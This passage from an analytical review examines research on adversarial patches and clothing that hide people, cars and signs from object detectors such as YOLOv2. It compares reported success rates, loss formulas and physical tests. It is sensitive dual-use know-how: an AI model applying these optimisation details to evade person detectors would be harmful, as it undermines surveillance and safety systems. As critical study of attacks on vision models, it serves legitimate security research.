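Suppose a photograph contains ten people and the detector finds eight. If it finds only two after the program adds the patches, recall is 2 out of 8, or 25%, although the detector now finds only 20% of the people present. This definition avoids crediting the patch for people the detector had already missed. But recall then measures the share of the detector's earlier detections that remain, including any false ones, and does not measure how good the detector was to begin with.

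Thys and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 by drawing a diagonal line across the plot of precision against recall and taking the point where it met the curve for the unaltered photographs. They describe this as a typical way to choose a working point. On a perfect curve, however, the line meets the corner where precision and recall are both 100%, which the detector reaches once the threshold is low enough to keep every box that counts as correct. The value of 0.4 therefore probably reflects the cut-off that produced those boxes, and a real surveillance system might use a different one.

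### The printed patch on camera

Thys and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed people holding it. They write that it "seems to work quite well" and provide still pictures and a video. But they did not count the frames in which the detector missed the person, and they do not report distances or the number of participants. All the recall figures come from the digital test.

The position of the patch mattered in both tests. In the digital examples where the detector still found someone, the patch was not aligned with the centre of the person. On camera, holding it in the right place also seemed quite important. Thys and colleagues attribute this to having optimised the patch in a fixed position.

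A year later, *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported how often the patch worked, though under different conditions. The researchers ran the published code on their own videos of people, resized the pattern to match their own design and printed it on a T-shirt. They counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes. Against YOLOv2, the patch succeeded in 24% of frames when they added it digitally and in 18% when someone wore the printed shirt.

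These rates are far below 73.5%, even though Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, which makes it easier to hide someone than 0.4 does. Printing and filming can't explain most of the difference, because the digital version had already failed in 76% of frames. Xu and colleagues blame the T-shirt, which wrinkles as its wearer moves, while cardboard stays flat. Their result is weak evidence about how well the original cardboard patch worked, but it is a reason not to treat the digital recall as a success rate for people walking around.

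Patches worked much better for Liang and colleagues. YOLO detected the person in all 50 of their unaltered examples and in none of the 50 with a patch. However, they had spent hundreds of hours building this collection to test a defence, so it was not a random sample of attempts. Their defence painted grey the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores, and YOLO then detected the person in 46 of the 50 patched examples.

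### The same method on other detectors

Thys and colleagues attacked only YOLOv2 and reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. *T-SEA* (2022) applied their 2019 method to eight detectors, computing each patch on Inria's 614 training photographs and measuring its effect on the 288 test photographs. Like the original paper, it treated each detector's output on unaltered photographs as correct, so average precision without a patch is 100. The table gives the results for six of the eight detectors.

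| Detector | Plain grey patch | Patch computed on YOLOv2 | Patch computed on the same detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 67.75 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| YOLOv3 | 76.22 | 40.26 | 13.89 |
| YOLOv4 | 75.22 | 48.49 | 19.67 |
| YOLOv5 | 81.86 | 43.38 | 13.39 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.75 | 39.27 | 8.62 |
| SSD | 72.05 | 41.28 | 15.10 |

The method works on more than one detector. Faster R-CNN was almost as vulnerable as YOLOv2 when the attacker computed the patch on it directly, so the poor transfer that Thys and colleagues saw does not mean Faster R-CNN resists such patches. Even the patch computed on YOLOv2 lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 22 points more than a grey square did.

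Some of the difficulty with transfer came from details of the optimisation. *T-SEA* changed only the optimiser's step-size schedule and the size of the patch during training. Neither change affected how varied the photographs were. Together they lowered the average precision of the seven detectors other than YOLOv2 from 36.46 to 16.59. The smaller training patch apparently encouraged coarser patterns, which survive better when the patch shrinks in the image.

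There is less evidence for newer models. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that the 2019 method lowered average precision from 100 to 16.24 on YOLOv8 and to 15.78 on YOLOv9. But its figures for YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 match those in *T-SEA* to the second decimal place, so they are probably not new measurements. Its figure for Faster R-CNN is 39.41, compared with 8.62 in *T-SEA*, so it is hard to tell how closely the two papers followed the same procedure.

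YOLOv10 no longer has an objectness score, so attackers cannot use the objective that worked best in 2019. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer and colleagues instead lowered the detector's confidence in the class "person". They computed their patches on Inria and tested them on COCO, where the unaltered detector had an average precision of 0.59 for people on the strict measure. Grey squares on about half of the people, with others at random places in the pictures, reduced this to 0.52. The adversarial patterns lowered it by at most another 0.16 in the simplest of the four experiments, some of which used detectors trained to resist patches. The larger effects in *T-SEA* are not comparable, because about half of the people in this test carried no patch.

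Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Against undefended detectors, the 2019 method was the strongest of the five attacks they examined more closely. It left average precision at 33.89, compared with 36.57 for the patch from *T-SEA* and more than 70 for two designs meant to look natural. *DAP* also found the 2019 patch the strongest of five designs on most detectors, but describes it as unrealistic and easy to notice.

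A newer detector is not always harder to fool. When Zheng and colleagues attacked undefended models, average precision across all attacks was 65.14 for YOLOv7 but only 4.56 for Deformable DETR, a detection transformer. The models may have faced different mixes of attacks, because the researchers made 94 kinds of patch and covering every combination of attack and detector would have required 143. They also printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them at three, six and nine metres. The patches weakened with distance, and average precision rose from about 60% to 85%.

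### People outside the Inria photographs

*T-SEA* also tested whether a patch computed on Inria's pedestrians works on other people. It used YOLOv5 and two other image collections: 1,684 COCO photographs of people in places such as sports grounds, forests and the sea, and 559 security-camera images of people.

| Test photographs | YOLOv5's average precision with the 2019 method's patch |
|---|---|
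| Inria | 13.39 |
| Security cameras | 38.07 |
| COCO | 45.83 |

The patch was much less effective on the new photographs. The result for security cameras is especially relevant because Thys and colleagues chose Inria with surveillance in mind. Their digital success rate would probably have been lower on a more varied set of people.

The collections differ in more than the people's appearance, which weakens this apparent support for the argument from variety. COCO includes people cut off by the edge of the picture, so the centre of the box may fall on a shoulder or a face. Security cameras often film from above. *T-SEA* gives no results for a grey patch on either collection, so it is also unclear how much a plain square would have hidden.

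The drop also measures how badly a patch computed on one set of people works on another. *T-SEA* did not compare this patch with one computed on COCO, which might have done better on COCO's images. If it did, the attacker's problem would be a lack of suitable photographs; otherwise, there would be better evidence that one pattern cannot cover so many kinds of person.

### 73.5% of people and 72.5% of frames

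The objectness patch made YOLOv2 miss 73.5% of people. The stop-sign poster that Eykholt and colleagues filmed outdoors made the same detector miss the sign in 72.5% of frames. These figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that people are as easy to hide as stop signs.

| | Patch for people | Poster for a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Pasted into stored photographs | Printed and filmed |
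| Unit counted | People the detector had found without a patch | Frames of video |
| Objects tested | Pedestrians in 288 photographs | One kind of sign in 215 frames |
| Detection threshold | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Area covered | Part of the body | The whole sign |

Some of these differences favoured the patch for people. It did not have to work after being printed or photographed, and because the threshold was higher, it did not have to lower a score as far. Under the conditions of the stop-sign test, the patch would probably have hidden fewer than 73.5% of people.

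The poster had the advantage of covering the whole sign, and outdoors its success rate was 9 points higher than that of Eykholt's two stickers, which covered less. A pattern covering a person from head to foot might have done much better than a square on the torso. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to correct for them, so the near-identical percentages don't show whether people are harder to hide.

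The T-shirt test by Xu and colleagues is a closer match in that they also printed the pattern and filmed it in front of YOLOv2. Their 18% is far below the poster's 72.5%, despite a threshold that made the task easier, which suggests that people are harder targets in practice. But variety among people does not seem to be the main reason. The 2019 patch succeeded in 19% of frames indoors and 17% outdoors, and still in 17% when Xu and colleagues filmed people and places that had not appeared in the training videos. These results are limited evidence, because the success rate was already too low to fall much further and everyone who wore the patch had the same style of white T-shirt, which made the test less varied than a street. Even so, the patch was already failing on familiar people, and the movement of their bodies and clothes is a more likely cause than differences between them.

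## Cars, clothing and moving bodies as tests of the explanation

Pedestrians pose several difficulties that stop signs don't. They differ from one another, bend, turn away from the camera and wear clothes that fold. From 2019 onwards, researchers attacked targets with only some of these difficulties, so their results help show how much each one matters. Cars differ in shape and colour but don't bend, while a printed shirt folds even if the same person always wears it. Most of these early studies used YOLOv2 and other detectors of that period, so they are better evidence about how targets differ than about how detectors perform in 2026.

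### Three cars

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory and colleagues (2020) tried to hide a parked car from YOLOv2. No flat pattern can face the camera from every side of a car, so they attached screens to its back and left side and switched patterns as the camera moved. They computed the patterns from video of one Hyundai Elantra, then filmed the car from four metres away in an underground car park. A frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 detected no car, even if it detected a bus or a truck instead.

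Changes in viewing angle made the attack harder even though the car stayed the same. With one screen on the back showing a fixed pattern, the attack worked in 43% of frames. A second screen on the side raised this to 74%.

The best combination of screens and patterns worked in 80% of frames over a quarter circle around the car. Hoory and colleagues then put the same patterns on two other cars and filmed them along the same route.

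| Car | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hyundai Elantra, used to compute the patterns | 80% |
| Fiat Tipo, similar in appearance and colour | 71% |
| Toyota Corolla, different in colour | 51% |

This test changed the car but kept the patterns, detector and camera route the same, as a test of intra-class variety requires. The attack lost 29 percentage points on the car that looked least like the original, as expected if variety within a class makes attacks harder. But two extra cars are a very small sample, and Hoory and colleagues do not report how often YOLOv2 missed each car without a pattern. Because the patterns were made from a single car, the test measures how well they work on other cars, not how well an attacker could do with photographs of many cars. Hoory and colleagues expected more varied training images to help but did not try them.

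Other changes made a larger difference than the change of car. Outdoors at noon, when sunlight reflected off the screens, the best success rate was 23%. Patterns that lowered objectness worked in 40% of frames over the quarter circle, compared with 80% for patterns that lowered the product of objectness and class score. Thys and colleagues had found that lowering objectness alone worked better for people.

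### A shirt that folds

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of folding cloth by computing patterns with and without a model of how a T-shirt deforms. They first filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard, whose 8 × 16 corners a program can locate in each frame. They could then measure how the cloth had moved by comparing the corners in two frames.

They described this movement with a thin plate spline (TPS), a formula for bending a flat sheet smoothly. For a point at position $(\phi, \psi)$ on the sheet, the horizontal shift is

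$$\Delta = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(d_i), \qquad U(d) = d^2 \log d,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the point to the $i$-th corner. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. The program chooses the constants $a$ and $c$ to match the measured movement of the corners.

The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly, as when someone moves or slightly tilts a piece of cardboard. The sum adds the local bends needed to reproduce, for example, a fold that narrows the squares on the left of the chest but not those on the right. The optimiser averaged the attack's score over these deformations as well as the usual changes in size, light and blur, extending expectation over transformation (EOT) to cloth.

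The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes.

| Detector | Test | Without the cloth model | With the cloth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Digital | 48% | 74% |
| YOLOv2 | Printed shirt | 37% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | Digital | 34% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | Printed shirt | 26% | 47% |

The cloth model raised the success rate by 20 to 27 percentage points in all four comparisons. The methods with and without it used the same training videos, detectors and style of shirt. Differences between people are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, and folds in the cloth make the attack harder whoever wears the shirt.

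The wearer's pose also affected the attack. With the camera one to two metres away and straight ahead, the pattern made with the cloth model worked in 63% of frames when the wearer ran on the spot, 53% when the wearer crouched and 32% when the wearer sat. Without the model, the figures were 52%, 27% and 26%. The model helped least with sitting, which hides part of the shirt, and modelling folds cannot make up for the hidden part of the pattern. The attack also weakened sharply when the camera was 30 degrees to the side.

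Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, reached the opposite conclusion about this kind of model. They added random TPS deformations to their own attack, and the resulting pattern worked less well than one made without them, both on flat posters and on clothes. They suspect that the deformations made the optimisation too difficult. *DAP* reports a similar effect for patches made with a generative network, which restricts the patch to realistic-looking images. Training with noise, rotation and creases weakened the patch, raising the detector's average precision from 23.43 to 29.82.

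One possible reason for the disagreement is that Xu and colleagues measured how a real shirt folds, whereas Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling. The first patch was optimised only for deformations that the cameras had recorded. The second may have been weaker because it was optimised largely for folds that rarely occur. Nobody in these studies compared the two kinds of deformation in the same attack, so this is a guess.

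Movement also seems to make the attack less successful when the attacker allows for folds. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) describes printed clothes designed to withstand wrinkles, curvature, changes of angle and partial covering. Against YOLOv2, the clothes had success rates of up to 100% on people who stood still and up to 77% on people who moved. These are the best results in each condition, so the 23-point difference only roughly indicates how much movement reduces success.

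### Training on thousands of people

Wu and colleagues wanted one pattern that would hide many people in many scenes. They computed it on 10,000 randomly chosen COCO images that contained people. As in the 2019 method, the program pasted a randomly altered copy of the patch onto each person it detected. It then lowered the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I}\sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\; 0\}^2.$$

Here $I$ is an image, $\theta$ describes the random alterations, and $S_i$ is the detector's raw score for box $i$. A positive score means that the detector predicts an object or person is present. If three boxes score 2, −0.5 and −3, they add 9, 0.25 and 0 to the loss. The optimiser therefore works mostly on lowering the first score and not at all on the last, whose box the detector will discard anyway.

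The table gives the average precision for people in COCO images.

| Detector | No patch | Grey patch | Patch computed on YOLOv2 | Patch computed on the same detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 18.1 | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (FPN version) | 82.2 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 23.5 |

The patch computed on YOLOv2 reduced that detector's average precision on COCO to 17% of its original value, although COCO shows people in far more situations than the Inria photographs do. *T-SEA* found that a patch computed on Inria with the 2019 method left YOLOv5 at 46% of its original score on COCO. The two tests used different detectors, patch sizes and definitions of a correct answer, but the comparison still suggests that the earlier patch did badly on COCO partly because it was not optimised on suitable photographs. A single pattern can affect a much more varied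 set of people if the training images are varied too.

More varied training images did not always matter, though. When Wu and colleagues printed their patches as posters, one trained on Inria images was surprisingly successful against YOLOv2, but it transferred less well to other detectors than the patches trained on COCO.

They also applied the method to horses and buses, which allows a comparison between classes. The table gives the average precision on PASCAL VOC.

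| Patch | Horses | Buses | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Grey | 22.7 | 26.9 | 35.8 |
| Computed for horses | 27.9 | 26.4 | 16.0 |
| Computed for buses | 20.8 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Computed for people | 8.3 | 13.5 | 5.5 |

The patch for people was the most successful on its own class, but it should have been the least successful if people were harder to hide because they vary so much. It even hid horses and buses better than the patches made for them, and the patch for horses did worse on horses than a plain grey patch. In *TPatch*, by contrast, people were the hardest of eight classes.

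Neither ranking isolates the effect of variety, because the classes also differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues think the patch for people may work on other classes because people often appear beside those objects. They also chose the patch's proportions to match a human torso, and COCO probably contains many more pictures of people than of horses. Still, the result shows that a varied class is not necessarily harder to attack.

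### From the screen to the sweatshirt

The patches lost much of their effect in physical tests. Wu and colleagues printed several designs on clothes and photographed one person wearing them at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Sweatshirts with patterns computed on YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time but worked poorly against other detectors. Because the photographs all show the same person, differences between wearers cannot explain why a pattern worked in some photographs and failed in others.

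To find out why patches worked less well in physical tests than in digital ones, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed 20 COCO images, put small paper patches on the people and objects in them, and photographed the result. This removed moving bodies and fabric from the test but still required printing and a camera. The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than on the large posters. Wu and colleagues conclude that the camera's processing, limited resolution and image compression account for most of the loss.

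That conclusion fits the experiment, although 20 images is a small sample. It also fits a result from Xu and colleagues, who varied the penalty on abrupt differences between pixels. With a weak penalty, their pattern succeeded in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of physical ones. A stronger penalty lowered the digital rate to 74% but raised the physical rate to 57%, because the camera recorded the smoother pattern better. Both studies therefore attribute part of the loss to the camera, regardless of who wears the pattern. Digital tests still helped in choosing a pattern, since Wu and colleagues found that patches that did better digitally generally did better as posters too.

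### A pattern for every side

When a person turns around, a patch on their chest goes out of view. If many copies of the patch are printed across a garment, the camera may see only parts of adjacent copies, which do not work well alone. Hu, Huang and colleagues called this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) and designed a texture in which every part should work.

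The researchers made the texture in two stages. First they trained a network to turn random numbers into patches that lowered a detector's scores. The network applies the same calculation at every position, so it can produce a texture of any size. They then searched for a small block of input numbers that, when repeated, would produce a texture effective at lowering the scores. During this search, they treated the block's opposite edges as joined, left to right and top to bottom, so that the texture would stay continuous where two blocks meet.

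In a digital test on Inria, the 2019 patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 100 on the unaltered photographs to 35.2. When Hu and colleagues covered a surface with copies of it and cut out squares at random, the score was 82.7. Random squares from their own texture gave 36.2, so making every part of the pattern effective barely weakened the attack, at least digitally. A different design can therefore largely overcome the lack of a fixed place for the patch, which Thys and colleagues listed among the difficulties of attacking people.

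For the physical test, two men and a woman each wore every garment and turned in a full circle two metres from the camera, once indoors and once outdoors. This gave 192 frames per garment. The table shows how often YOLOv2 missed the wearer, averaged over detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Garment | Share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer |
|---|---|
| Clothing with random colours | 9.2% |
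| Skirt with the adversarial texture | 28.7% |
| T-shirt with the adversarial texture | 77.1% |
| Dress with the adversarial texture | 89.3% |

The texture hid the wearers in almost every frame shot from directly in front or behind, and less often from the side, where less cloth is visible. The older patches worked mainly when the wearer faced the camera.

A skirt and a dress differed by 61 points, although the people and the texture were the same. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the area visible to the camera, though position on the body may matter too. This result supports the suggestion that coverage partly explains the difference between people and stop signs.

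Hu and colleagues optimised the texture on Inria's pedestrians and tested it on three other people. Its high success rate is evidence against the idea that differences between people make such an attack impractical. But the reported results are averages over the three wearers, so they don't show whether the texture worked equally well on all of them.

### Pedestrian patches in April 2026

By 2026, researchers were attacking newer detectors, but their physical tests had not become much more informative. Yan and colleagues combine three objectives in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, published in April. One lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, another makes the boxes fit the person less closely, and the third is meant to make non-maximum suppression remove them. The researchers computed patches on eight detectors. For five of them, the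 table gives the average precision that remained when they attacked each detector with the patch computed on it. As in the 2019 test, unaltered photographs score 100 by definition.

| Detector | Inria | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| YOLOv5 | 6.19 | 3.55 |
| YOLOv8 | 7.42 | 2.78 |
| YOLOv9 | 6.95 | 2.52 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40 | 8.31 |

In Yan and colleagues' table, the attack was stronger on COCO than on Inria for all eight detectors, although COCO's people and scenes are more varied. That would be evidence against the idea that varied targets are harder to attack, but they write in the text that their attacks were generally more effective on Inria, which contradicts the table.

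The transfer results have a similar problem. According to the table's labels, a patch computed on YOLOv2 reduces Faster R-CNN's score on Inria to 1.15, but the text describes the rows and columns the other way round, which would make the score 44.25. A score of 1.15 would make the patch extremely successful, rather than moderately so. This doesn't affect the figures in the table above, because each comes from a patch tested on the detector it was computed on.

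In the physical tests, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. Yan and colleagues tested three distances, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and three angles, up to 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. They report high success rates, but 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. A patch that works 86% of the time would succeed in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. They also do not say how many volunteers took part. The tests are reasonable evidence that the patch can work at close range, but they show almost nothing about whether it works equally well on different people.

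### One patch in a reconstructed scene

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, May 2026) examines viewing variation much more closely. Yuan and Zhang photograph a real scene from many positions and use 3D Gaussian splatting to build a three-dimensional model of it from small, soft-edged blobs of colour. They compute a patch on one view, attach it to the object in the model, and render the scene from other positions without changing the patch. In their large-scale tests, they render 2,457 views of each scene.

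They first checked the method against real photographs of seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed a patch for each object, photographed it from many positions and rendered the model from the same positions. For comparison, they warped a flat picture of the patch to fit each view and pasted it into the image, much as many digital tests do. The table shows how often each version made a classifier output the attacker's chosen label.

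| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Patch in the 3D model | Flat picture pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

At close range and steep angles, the flat picture succeeded in 60% of images, while the printed patch almost never did. Digital tests that paste a flat patch onto people may exaggerate success in the same way when the wearer turns to the side. The three-dimensional model was much more accurate at close range and steep angles, but it overestimated the attack's success from farther away. Yuan and Zhang give the model's overall agreement as 99.30%, but the figure is that high partly because errors in different positions cancel out.

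Each patch had to work on only one rigid, unchanging object, but the printed patches still failed in more than half of the photographs. Changes of view alone can therefore make a patch fail, so an attack can be difficult even on a uniform, rigid target.

Yuan and Zhang tested patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs. A patch usually worked best near the view they had used to compute it, and its success fell as the camera moved away from that view. Patches optimised without expectation over transformation (EOT) had almost no effect from other views. Most of EOT's benefit came from varying angle, size and position, while simulated blur and camera noise added little. When the aim was to hide an object, two newer detectors, YOLOv8 and the detection transformer RT-DETR, also failed to detect it from different ranges of views.

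All of these scenes were mostly static, and the method does not model cloth or moving bodies. It measures how much changes in viewing conditions weaken a patch when the object stays fixed, but not how much differences between people weaken it.

### New wearers

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about different people. They tested their shirt on people and in places that did not appear in the training videos. Against YOLOv2, it worked in 59% of frames from these tests, compared with 64% in familiar indoor settings and 47% in familiar outdoor ones. Against Faster R-CNN, the figures were 48%, 50% and 42%. In further tests with five new people, it worked in 73% of frames in an office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads.

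These rates did not clearly fall when the wearer changed. Hoory and colleagues did find a drop between cars, but their patterns came from a single car, while Xu and colleagues do not state how many people appeared in their training videos. The matching white T-shirts also removed much of the variety in clothing.

The same pattern did much worse on a more varied set of people. When Hu and colleagues copied it onto Inria's pedestrians, YOLOv2 still detected them with an average precision of 74.4, compared with 35.2 for the 2019 patch. They note that Xu and colleagues had computed their pattern on a private collection of videos, whereas the 2019 patch was computed on Inria itself. Copying the pattern from a published picture probably didn't cause the weaker result, because the 2019 patch was also copied and did slightly better than a version Hu and colleagues recomputed with the original code.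 But the people in Inria differ from those in the videos in pose, surroundings and size in the image, as well as in clothing.

None of these studies isolates variety between people. Xu and colleagues changed the people and the places together, and the move to Inria changed almost everything. The test on three cars comes closest, since it changed only the car and kept the patterns and the camera's route the same. An equivalent test on people would put the same printed pattern on many wearers with different builds and clothes, in the same pose and place, and report the success rate for each. Computing patterns from photographs of one, ten and a hundred wearers would then show whether the larger sets prevent failures on new people.
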